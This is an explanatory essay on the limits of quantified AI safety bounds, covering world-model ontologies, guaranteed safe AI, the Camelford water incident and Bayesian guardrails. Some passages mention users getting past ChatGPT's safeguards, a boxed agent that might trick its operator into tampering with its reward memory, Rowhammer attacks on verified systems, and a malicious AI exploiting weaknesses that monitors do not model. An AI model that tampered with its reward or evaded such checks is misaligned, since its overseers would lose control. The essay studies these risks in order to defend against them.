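# Events a World Model Cannot Represent and the Limits of Quantified AI Safety Bounds

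## World models, their ontologies and the safety bounds computed from them

A quantified safety bound is an upper limit on the probability that a system causes harm over some period, such as one chance in a million per year. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to pass strict safety certification, and some researchers want developers of powerful AI systems to provide numerical safety guarantees. Nobody can measure a probability that small by watching a single system for a few months, so the bound has to be calculated using a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.

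Every world model has an ontology, which is the set of objects, variables and states it can describe. A model of a road junction might include cars, lanes and traffic lights but not fallen trees. A tree falling across the junction would then be an unrepresented event, meaning a real event that no outcome in the model describes. If someone uses the model to calculate a limit on the probability of harm, the result is an in-model bound, which assumes that the model is adequate. Judging how much an in-model bound is worth when unrepresented events can happen involves both probability theory and engineering practice.

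### The probability terms

A model of two pumps, A and B, might cover only whether each one runs or stops on a given day. It then has four possible outcomes: both run, only A stops, only B stops, or both stop. These four make up the outcome space, the set of all outcomes over which the model defines probabilities. An event is any set of outcomes. For example, the event "at least one pump stops" contains the last three.

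A probability distribution gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. If each pump stops on 2% of days and neither affects the other, both run with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, each pump stops alone with probability 0.0196, and both stop with probability 0.0004. The event "at least one pump stops" has probability 0.0396.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability greater than zero. Suppose now that both pumps draw power from one cable, which fails on 2% of days, and that nothing else ever stops them. The support shrinks to two outcomes, both running and both stopped. "A alone stops" is still in the outcome space, with probability zero. The model assigns no probability, not even zero, to a burst pipe in the next street, because no combination of running and stopped pumps describes it.

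A Bayesian system starts by dividing its belief among a set of candidate theories, called its hypothesis class, and then revises its belief in each theory according to how well that theory predicted the data. Suppose the class contains only the two theories above, separate faults and a shared cable, and belief is split evenly between them. One day both pumps stop. The shared-cable theory gave that outcome a probability of 0.02, fifty times the 0.0004 given by the separate-faults theory, so belief in the shared cable rises from 50% to about 98%. A third theory, that one pump's failure overloads the other, could be true, but it receives no belief before or after the pumps stop because it is not in the class.

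The ontology of this small model is two pumps with two states each. Adding a variable for water pressure would enlarge both the ontology and the outcome space.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known proposal for certifying AI systems in this way is "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They first argue that testing can miss serious faults. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results may also stop applying when conditions change. A million miles of safe driving by an autonomous vehicle suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that inference would no longer hold if other drivers became more aggressive around such vehicles as they got used to them.

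The alternative has three parts:

- The world model predicts how the AI's surroundings would change if the AI produced a particular output.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can audit, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

A verifier needs a world model to assess harm because harm is an outcome in the world. Without a world model, it can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a program never prints a certain string. The guarantee may be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof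 short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary ad hoc testing is Level 1, and a sound bound on the probability of failure, the kind of guarantee discussed here, is Level 9.

Under the same definition, the world model should represent every potential future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, overapproximate those effects conservatively. Overapproximating means including more behaviour in the model than will occur in the world. For example, a modeller who cannot predict how much water a town will draw can allow any flow from zero to the capacity of the pipe. A system that is safe across that range is safe for the actual flow.

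The same paper grants that a world model need not be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system operates. A modeller therefore has to decide which effects bear on safety before seeing them. The verifier cannot help with that decision, because it only compares the system with the specification inside the model. The people who build and audit the model have to compare it with the world. It is disputed whether anyone can meet these demands for an AI system that acts in open surroundings.

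### An AI controller at a waterworks

A hypothetical AI system doses chlorine at a waterworks. Its world model has variables for water flow, chlorine level, pump status and sensor error. The specification requires the chlorine concentration to stay within safe limits, and the verifier bounds the yearly probability of an unsafe dose at one in a million.

Engineers can calculate such a figure with a fault tree, a standard method that combines the failure probabilities of components. Suppose that, in the model, an unsafe dose occurs only if two chlorine sensors misread together. If each sensor has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading in a given year, and the two fail independently, the chance that both misread that year is at most 1 in 1,000,000.

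The world model has no variable for a delivery of the wrong chemical into the tank. The arithmetic and every step in the proof certificate are still correct. The specification has the same gap because engineers write it in terms of the model's variables, so a rule about chlorine can be satisfied while people drink water containing another chemical.

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would give if it worked. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the waterworks, to help judge whether a better world model would have caught the problem.

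| Level | World model | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller that learned from past dosing records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts chlorine readings from valve settings |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which developers test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A learned system that proposes many causal accounts of the works, checked against published models of chlorine decay |
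| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts audit in full | A causal model of flow, pumps, sensors and chlorine that water engineers go through line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Equations for flow and mixing, with a proof that they agree with physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that the control program never issues a command above a fixed limit, whatever its inputs |

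Moving to a higher level does not necessarily add the delivery to the model. At Level 3, an auditor may or may not think of it. At Level 4, the physics of mixing could be perfect and the result still wrong, since physics does not determine what a driver pours into the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a perfect model of physical dynamics is not enough for safety, because safety questions also depend on initial conditions that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Level 5 avoids the problem, but it can only guarantee properties that hold in any world, which can include a limit on the controller's commands but not a limit on what comes out of people's taps.

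Most of what machine learning researchers now call world models would probably count as Level 1. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, uses the term for learned models that predict the consequences of actions. Such a model compresses past observations into an internal state and then, for a candidate action, outputs a distribution over what comes next. Some generate future video frames, and others predict which regions of space will be occupied. MuZero, which plans by tree search, predicts only the quantities it needs for planning and never reconstructs its observations. The survey distinguishes these models from digital twins, which engineers keep synchronized with a particular physical asset, and from simulators built from physical equations, which can include explicit assumptions about where they are valid.

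The ontology of a learned model is harder to inspect because there is often no list of variables that an auditor could read. An engineer reviewing a hand-written model of the waterworks could at least notice that "tank contents" is absent from the list. In a learned model, the training data and objective determine what the internal state retains. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and yet differ in a variable needed to choose between safe actions. Zou (2026) draws a related distinction between prediction and assurance in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, arguing that current models are good at learning statistical regularities but that operating assumptions and safety constraints often remain outside the model.

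### The Camelford incident

A delivery much like the imagined one took place on 6 July 1988 at the Lowermoor water treatment works near Camelford in Cornwall, in south-west England. The works was largely automatic and had no staff on site. A relief tanker driver discharged 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate solution into the chlorine contact tank, where chlorine disinfects the water, instead of into a storage tank. The fullest official account is the *Subgroup Report on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2013) by the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government on chemical hazards.

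The works routinely added aluminium sulphate in controlled amounts at the start of treatment to make suspended matter clump together. Later stages removed the clumps along with most of the aluminium. The contact tank came after all of those stages, immediately before the reservoir that fed the mains.

The discharge ended at 5.40 in the afternoon. From about eight o'clock customers complained that the water tasted unpleasant and felt sticky. The water authority blamed the acidity on a problem with the lime-dosing plant. At about eleven it began to flush the pipes, which drew much of the aluminium sulphate out of the tank and the reservoir into the distribution system and local rivers. Someone discovered where the load had gone only on the morning of 8 July, after noticing that the level in the aluminium sulphate storage tank was low. About 20,000 people were in the supply area in summer, though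 not all of them would have drunk contaminated water. The Committee on Toxicity judged lasting harm from the aluminium unlikely but recommended further studies, particularly of people who were infants or unborn at the time. BBC News reported in *Camelford water poisoning* that a coroner had said the incident may have contributed to one resident's death.

The Lowermoor incident shows how an event can look to people whose working picture of a plant doesn't include it, though it is not a failed guarantee, because the plant had no AI controller or verifier. The authority had a familiar explanation for acid water, and it acted on that explanation in a way that spread the contamination. *Public Water Supply Contamination* (Marsh, 2023), a one-page engineering summary, lists an unreliable lime pump among the critical factors because it masked the problem. It also lists unlabelled tanks and a common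 key for every lock on the site.

The event could have been imagined in advance. Marsh names inadequate assessment of chemical overdosing as a root cause and recommends hazard studies that cover chemicals bypassing treatment steps. An event is unrepresented only relative to a particular model, and another modeller, or the same one with more time, might have included this one.

### Wrong parameters, missing theories and missing events

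The waterworks bound can fail in three quite different ways.

The model may contain a wrong parameter. If each sensor's yearly probability of misreading is 1 in 100 instead of the model's 1 in 1,000, the probability that both misread is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the bound. Engineers can find this error by counting misreadings.

The true theory may be missing from the hypothesis class. Suppose every theory in the class treats the sensors as independent, but they share a damp housing and tend to fail together. Even if each sensor's own failure rate is exactly right, the chance that both misread could be as high as 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the bound. Counting each sensor's failures separately would not reveal the correlation. However, the outcome space includes "both sensors misread", so the model can record the event when it happens, and a few such records would be evidence against every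 theory in the class.

The event may be missing from the outcome space, as the wrong delivery is. Changing the sensor failure rate or the theory of how the sensors depend on each other does not add the delivery to the outcome space, so someone has to add a variable. Until then, the model's input data may look normal even after the event has occurred, because none of the model's variables represents what else is in the water.

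Whether a theory or an event is missing depends on which variables the modeller picks. If the waterworks model included acidity, it could describe the outcome of the delivery, very acid water, but not the cause. The water authority was in roughly this position on the evening of 6 July. If the model included only chlorine, it could not describe the outcome either. A missing event is the hardest of these faults for a quantified guarantee to deal with, because the model's probabilities already add up to 1 without it.

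Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for a wrong model. If we have reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model for n steps, then it should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the waterworks, with one step per day and an ε of one in a million, this gives (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁵, or about 0.999635. The yearly chance of failure is then up to 0.000365, which is 365 times the in-model bound. The formula is sound whatever the source of the error, including missing events, but the verifier takes ε as an input rather than computing it, so somebody has to justify its value.

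### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

Discussions of when anyone can justify a number like ε usually refer to the economist Frank Knight. His *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, we know how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience, as in insurance. With uncertainty we do not, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that it belongs to no such group.

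Sensor misreadings are risk in this sense if the manufacturer has records from thousands of similar sensors. The chance that a newly built AI controller meets a condition its designers left out is much closer to uncertainty, because it is unclear which cases would count as similar. Knight also observed that people faced with a single case still put a number on their opinion, and then treat it like any other probability. So a figure in a safety argument may be an opinion rather than a measurement.

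Later writers use "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where no single probability can be justified, and a world model in guaranteed safe AI is meant to handle this as well as Bayesian uncertainty. Having no justified probability for an event is different from having no description of it. In Knight's typical case, a producer must guess how much of a product people will want, and knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. But after listing five ways in which people differ in dealing with uncertainty, Knight added that one should perhaps include a sixth factor, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

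A tanker delivering to the wrong tank is much more ordinary than that. An insurer with records of chemical deliveries could treat it as a risk in Knight's sense and charge a premium for it, but it would still be an unrepresented event in the waterworks model.

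## What a bound says about an event the model cannot represent

A model assigns no probability, not even zero, to an event its designers left out. People often say the probability is zero, which describes fairly well how people use such a model but is mathematically wrong. The omission is harder to correct than a zero, which someone only has to change to another number.

### No probability at all

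The four outcomes of the two-pump model form sixteen sets, counting the empty one, and the probability distribution assigns a value to each. The burst pipe in the next street is not one of these sets, so the distribution assigns it no probability, which is different from assigning it a probability of zero.

The model does include the outcome "A alone stops", which has probability zero under the shared-cable theory. An engineer who thinks this zero is a mistake can raise it to 0.001 and take the 0.001 from the other outcomes. The engineer would have to add an outcome to the model before doing the same for the burst pipe.

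Calculations of the probability of harm usually treat an event the model cannot represent as if it had zero probability. Engineers add up the probabilities of the harmful outcomes in the model, so an omitted event, such as a burst pipe, contributes nothing to the sum. Users cannot detect the omission by checking the total probability, because the represented outcomes, harmful and harmless, already add up to 1.

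Sometimes people record the event as an ordinary outcome instead. Suppose a contractor takes pump A away for repair. The pump is neither running nor stopped in the modeller's sense, but the log has only those two options, so the operator ticks "stopped". The model then treats that day like any other day on which A stopped.

### Cromwell's rule

Bayes' rule says how to revise the probability of a theory T after seeing data D:

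P(T given D) = P(T) × P(D given T) / P(D)

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that learns which of many world models is correct. To get each model's new weight, the agent multiplies the old weight by the probability the model gave to the agent's history, then divides by the probability that the weighted mixture of all the models gave to that history.

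Updating multiplies a theory's old weight by some factor, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data are. A theory that starts at one in a million can recover. Three independent observations, each a thousand times more likely under that theory than under its rivals, would raise its odds to about a thousand to one in favour.

The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone can settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter begging the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

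Bayes' rule gives no answer in one case, when every theory in the class gave the data probability zero, because the calculation then divides by zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore apply the rule only to histories that have positive probability under the mixture. This failure is fairly lucky for a modeller, since it makes people look for the reason. If someone has logged an event as an ordinary outcome, the calculation still runs, so it doesn't prompt anyone to investigate.

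Cromwell's rule applies only to the outcomes and theories already on the list. A modeller can give all four pump outcomes a positive probability, and every theory in the class a positive weight, and the burst pipe will still have no probability. Cohen and colleagues give positive weight to every world model in their class, but their bound, like other Bayesian bounds of this kind, depends on a separate assumption that the true environment is in the class.

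### How confidence can grow while the omission remains

Suppose that in fact, when either of the two pumps fails, the other overloads and stops within minutes. The model has one entry per day, so it cannot represent which pump stops first. Its hypothesis class still contains only the two theories, separate faults and a shared cable, and they start with equal probability.

The shared-cable theory assigns a probability of 0.98 to both pumps running on a given day, and the separate-faults theory assigns 0.9604. Each day that both pumps run therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the cable by about 1.02. After 100 such days the odds are 7.5 to 1, although neither pump has stopped yet. Then an overload stops both pumps, which multiplies the odds by 50, to about 377 to 1. The system now assigns the shared-cable theory a probability of 99.7%. The company replaces the cable, but the pumps continue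 to stop together.

Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the theories in the class, so when one theory loses probability, the others gain it, even if all of them are wrong. The cable theory's 99.7% means that it predicted the data much better than its only rival did.

Parameter estimates can improve in the same misleading way. Suppose a waterworks has a 2% chance of a wrong delivery each year. The chance of 30 years without one is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so a clean record would be unremarkable. Over those years the engineers would collect many sensor readings, and their estimate of the misreading rate would become very precise. The in-model bound would then rest on excellent data, but the chance of a wrong delivery would still be 2% per year.

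### Adding a region to the outcome space

A short calculation shows how far the true risk can be from the bound. Let p be the probability of harm according to the model. Now enlarge the outcome space with a region U, which contains everything that could happen and that the model cannot describe. Let u be the probability that the world ends up in U during the year, and let q be the probability of harm if it does. The total is then

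P(harm) = (1 − u)p + uq

If p is the waterworks figure of one in a million, u is one in ten thousand and q is one half, the total is 0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.5, which is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 51 times the in-model figure. The table keeps p and q the same and varies u.

| Probability of an unrepresented event (u) | Total probability of harm | Multiple of the in-model figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
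| 10⁻⁸ | 1.005 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.005 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 51 |
| 10⁻² | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | about 5,000 |

Once u is much larger than p, reducing p further barely lowers the total. If u is 10⁻⁴ and the engineers cut p a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, the total falls by only about 1%.

Adding U does not change the probability of any set of old outcomes, given that the world stays out of U. The model could therefore make perfectly calibrated predictions in every year without an unrepresented event, whether u were one in a hundred or one in a billion.

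We can make the total equal any number t strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing u and q. If t is larger than p, set q to 1 and u to (t − p)/(1 − p). If t is smaller than p, set q to 0 and u to 1 − t/p. The true risk can be smaller than p because some unrepresented events prevent harm. For example, a strike that closes the works for the whole year would stop it from poisoning anyone.

A cleverer verifier therefore cannot solve the problem. Two waterworks could have the same controller, specification and world model, even though u is zero at one and 1% at the other. A verifier that takes only those three inputs must return the same bound for both. If nothing limits u, the only bound sure to be correct for every waterworks that shares them is 1, which is useless.

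The in-model calculation supplies p but not a limit on u. The bound becomes useful again if another source shows that u is at most m. The total probability of harm is then at most p + m, even if every unrepresented event causes harm. People who set aside some probability that a safety argument is flawed are in effect choosing a value for m.

### A variable that the model averages out

The calculation with U suits events that fit none of the model's outcomes. But the wrong delivery may occur on a day with an ordinary record. In that case, it is better to think of a hidden variable that splits each of the model's outcomes in two.

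Let x be everything the model records on a given day, and let z be the contents of the tank, which are either right or wrong. The true probability of harm for a given record is

P(harm given x) = P(right given x) × P(harm given x and right) + P(wrong given x) × P(harm given x and wrong)

The model has no z, so it can represent only the average risk, which hides the difference between right and wrong contents. Suppose that right contents never cause harm, wrong contents cause harm half the time, and in the past the contents were wrong in two out of every million plant-years, regardless of what the model recorded. The model's figure of one in a million per year is then correct as an average.

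Now the company hires a new haulier whose drivers don't know the site, and the tank's contents are wrong in one plant-year out of 10,000. The risk rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵, although the distribution of x hasn't changed. For a works whose tank has the wrong contents now, the risk is one half. The same model, with the same numbers, is compatible with all of these risks.

The average may also depend on what the AI system does. Suppose the controller at the waterworks orders the chemicals as well. In its world model, suppliers differ only in price and delivery time, so it chooses the cheapest. If the cheapest suppliers tend to employ untrained drivers, the controller's choices will make wrong deliveries more common than they were in the records used to build the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note more generally that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should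 assume that conditions will shift.

Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which no amount of past data can reveal the relevant difference. Their theoretical agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximize its reward for the current episode only. The episode ends if the operator opens the door, so the agent should gain nothing by influencing the world outside.

However, two world models fit this agent's experience. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers are equal unless someone has tampered with the memory. But under the stored-number model, the agent might profit from tricking the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that alters the memory. A designer who had thought only of the entered number would not see this danger in any of the data.

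Cohen and colleagues include both kinds of world model in their class. To separate them, they assume that any sufficiently accurate world model of the dangerous kind needs more memory to run than the true one. The agent's prior then penalizes models that use a lot of memory during an episode, and with a severe enough penalty the agent will probably settle on a harmless model eventually. As evidence for the assumption, they note that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. This support is rather indirect, and the assumption comes from the designers, not from the agent's experience. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

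### Over-approximating everything that can happen

The definition of guaranteed safe AI includes the premise that the world model over-approximates all the relevant effects. This premise would restore the bound, because if everything that can happen in the world has a counterpart in the model, then u is zero and no hidden variable can push the risk above the bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a formal version of this idea, called a sound abstraction. It starts with a detailed description of a system's possible states and a rule for how they change. A modeller then writes a coarser description and specifies which coarse states stand for each detailed state. Roughly, the abstraction is sound if the coarse description allows a matching step for every step the detailed system can take. Every detailed history therefore has a coarse counterpart, so if no coarse history ends in harm, no detailed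 history does either.

A mathematician can prove that an abstraction is sound because the abstraction and the model it simplifies are both mathematical. For example, it may be possible to prove that the model allowing any flow up to the pipe's capacity covers a detailed hydraulic model of the town. But checking whether the hydraulic model matches the actual pipes requires observation. If the hydraulic model leaves out deliveries, the coarse model can cover it completely and still leave them out.

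Over-approximation works best when the modeller has the right variable and is unsure only of its value. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person without giving them probabilities. The verifier must then check the specification against every behaviour in the set. For a tanker driver, the modeller might list arriving on time, arriving late and not arriving. A controller that passes the check is safe in all of these cases, but the check does not cover what happens if the driver uses the wrong tank.

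The same paper's formal definition of a world model includes this limitation. For each state of the world and each action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. Every distribution in the set covers the same fixed collection of states, so adding distributions does not add states.

A modeller could go much further and let the contact tank hold any liquid at all, including the wrong delivery and every contaminant that nobody has thought of. But the liquid might then be poison, so no verifier could certify a controller that ever sends water to the town, and the bound would again be 1.

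Between these extremes, some designs protect against causes that nobody has listed. Suppose engineers add a valve that closes whenever the acidity of the outgoing water leaves a narrow range. If the valve and its sensor work, no water outside that range reaches the town, whatever the cause. Such a valve might well have stopped the highly acidic water at Lowermoor, even if its designers had never considered a mistaken delivery, but it would not stop a poison that doesn't affect acidity.

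In biology, a laboratory could similarly refuse to make any DNA sequence that codes for a protein that could help a virus enter human cells. This conservative rule would block some useful therapies, but it could also block viruses that no one has seen before. It would not block a sequence that causes harm when inserted directly into cells by gene editing. In both examples, the engineers have replaced a long list of causes with a short list of routes by which harm can occur. The short list is easier to check, but the guarantee still depends on the list being complete.

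### Physics as a complete ontology

Any harm an AI system does to people involves physical events. If the states of physics describe every physical event, then a model built on physics might seem to represent all of them.

Of the proposals, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) comes closest to relying on this premise. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can precisely model the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. Dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesis machines and military drones, would contain secure hardware that blocks each action until it has checked a proof that the action meets a specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said that "provable" here means the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

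Tegmark and Omohundro support their proposal with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that because computers have only finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. In this theorem, "model" means any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. A proof of safety therefore rules out harm in every structure that satisfies the axioms, but it does not apply to the real world if the real world does not satisfy them.

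Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In one such technique, Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software does not cover this event if the proof assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it.

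Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack, and they suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration, pressure and so on. Such a proof is difficult because it requires a complete list of the ways to attack a device, and their list of sensors is open-ended.

Their argument for proofs also makes omissions look more dangerous than my example of u = 10⁻⁴ would suggest.

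That figure would suit accidents, which happen without anyone looking for them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect a malicious AI to search its surroundings for any weakness and exploit it. Such an AI could also search for weaknesses outside the model, and u might then be far higher than any accident rate.

One objection to the physical premise is that our theories of physics may change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics is next revised. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) raises the related possibility that a theory describing the fields in our world could have infinitely many terms at the smallest distances, in which case nobody could write it down in full. Most of these theories appear to need only finitely many terms, but the evidence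 for this comes from relatively large distances.

For most AI systems this objection seems minor. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that there is good reason to think our best theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to present-day AI. The specification can also require that the system never leaves those domains. This reply is convincing for a waterworks, since no likely revision of particle physics will change what aluminium sulphate does to drinking water. It is less convincing for a system that might discover new physical effects. For instance, the sealed room that Cohen and colleagues designed blocks all known ways for information to travel through space.

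A more serious difficulty is that a complete physical ontology does not provide the probabilities. A full physical description of Cornwall in July 1988 would include the tanker, its load and its driver, and therefore the wrong delivery. But physics does not determine the initial conditions, and the verifier also needs to know what can enter the part of the world that the model covers. If the modeller assumes that nothing unexpected arrives by road, the calculation excludes the delivery, but if the modeller allows anything to arrive, the bound goes back to 1. To get a useful figure in between, someone has to estimate how likely it is that a driver will arrive and choose the wrong tank. The complete ontology helps because people can collect data on an event once they have described it, but they still have to justify the probability they assign to it.

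Computation is also a limit, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a waterworks atom by atom. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models based on fundamental physics are immensely complex to compute, and they suggest combining approximate models, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Tegmark and Omohundro call bounding the errors of such approximations a key challenge. Each approximation drops some variables. An engineer who models the contents of the contact tank as water drops the one that mattered at Lowermoor, even if the equations for water follow perfectly from physics.

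### The dispute over adequate models

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the cases that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spend that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

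Hatfield-Dodds's main example is the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that their products are safe. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Much of the genetic material in the human body has no known function, and he mentions the recent discovery of RNA in the gut that assembles itself into structures of unclear purpose. A model of the gut built before that discovery would have had no variable for those structures, however carefully experts had audited it.

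Researchers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, a proof that Tegmark and Omohundro say took "gargantuan effort". That proof relates two formal objects, the program and its specification. A proof that a DNA sequence cannot harm anyone would also need a formal description of human bodies and of what people might do with the sequence, so the success of formal verification on software does not settle whether such a proof is possible.

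Advocates can avoid some of this by proving less. Dalrymple and colleagues' easier targets include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a proof needs a list of pathogens and a model of the machine, but not a model of the human body. This goal is much more realistic, and the proof does not cover pathogens missing from the list. The same paper describes a more ambitious system that would bound the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully to that system.

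Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the general objection, one of which is that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. This is sound advice, but for unrepresented events it means supplying a limit on u, and the critics are asking where that limit would come from.

Another answer is that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans very reliably, as in the most worrying scenarios, then it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. But a planner needs only one course of action that works, and can correct mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to cover every relevant way in which things could go badly. Someone can reliably drive from London to Edinburgh without being able to list everything that might cause a crash. An AI can also do harm through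 something that neither it nor the verifier represents, which takes no planning ability.

Their broadest answer is that the objection applies to every safety strategy, because any strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

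The incompleteness of world models is not by itself a reason to prefer testing, because a tester also assumes, often without writing it down, that nothing important differs between the tests and later use. When assumptions are explicit, other people can examine them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures, and that regulators can challenge those assumptions.

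They also point to bridges as evidence that theory improves safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspection may deserve some of the credit, but it would be strange if theory had contributed nothing. However, these rates come from counting actual collapses, so they include failures from causes the designers had not considered, which an in-model bound leaves out.

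The reply doesn't establish the size of u. Every strategy rests on assumptions, but some may be more likely to fail than others, and writing the assumptions down doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is as small as one in a million. A world model also makes explicit only what its builders put into it. The safety case may state the assumption that nothing else matters in a single line, and an auditor can't check that line by reading the rest of the model.

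The reply also does not show that safety always requires a detailed world model. Some measures, such as keeping too little of a chemical on site to poison a town, require fewer assumptions about how an accident might begin. They still assume, among other things, that nobody brings in more of the chemical.

Suppose two teams assess the waterworks and neither thinks of deliveries. The testing team reports ten years without an unsafe dose. The modelling team reports a bound of one in a million and lists the variables in its model. An inspector who walks around the site with that list may notice a road, a gate and an inlet on the contact tank, and ask why none of them is in the model. The list makes that question easier to ask, as defenders of the modelling approach claim. If the inspector doesn't ask it, the list does not make the one-in-a-million figure any more reliable.

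## Bayesian bounds and larger classes of hypotheses

Basing a safety bound on the most worrying theories that remain plausible in a Bayesian system's hypothesis class makes the bound less dependent on a single world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves several such bounds. Nobody needs to know which theory is true for them to hold, but the true theory must be in the class and have a prior probability above zero.

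### The cautious theory

The bounds are meant for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm might exceed a threshold. Harm is a yes-or-no variable, and every theory gives it a probability for each action in each situation.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who is right. If they adopt the highest estimate of harm any member gives, they cannot underestimate the risk. But a large committee will usually include someone who predicts disaster whatever is done, so the method also takes into account how plausible each member's theory is.

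Suppose the AI controller at the waterworks proposes to raise the chlorine dose. The engineers started with equal belief in four theories, and the data have since shifted their belief as follows.

| Theory | Current belief | Probability that the action causes harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors fail independently | 0.900 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The sensors share a damp housing | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
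| The valve responds late | 0.009 | 0.2 | 0.0018 |
| The valve sticks open | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

The products add up to about 0.003, which is the average probability of harm across the theories. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product, here the late valve, and under it the probability of harm is 0.2. With a threshold of 1%, a guardrail would allow the action if it used the average and block it if it used the cautious theory.

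The simplest result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Belief in the true theory then tends to 1. Once it exceeds belief in every rival, a rival can have a larger product only by assigning a higher probability to harm, so from then on the cautious theory never understates the risk. The result does not specify how much data this takes. The assumption about the observations is also unrealistic for an AI that acts, because the AI's actions affect what it observes next.

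### How far belief in the truth can fall

When the data are not independent, belief in the true theory may never reach 1. Proposition 4.2 of the same paper gives the weaker guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this belief never falls below δ times its prior, the probability it started with.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, and belief is split evenly between the true theory and a single rival that puts the probability of heads at 90%. Let W be 1 divided by the belief in the true theory, so W starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, belief in the true theory falls to about 0.36 and W rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, that belief rises to about 0.83 and W falls to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the expected value of W after the toss is the average of 2.8 and 1.2, which is still 2.

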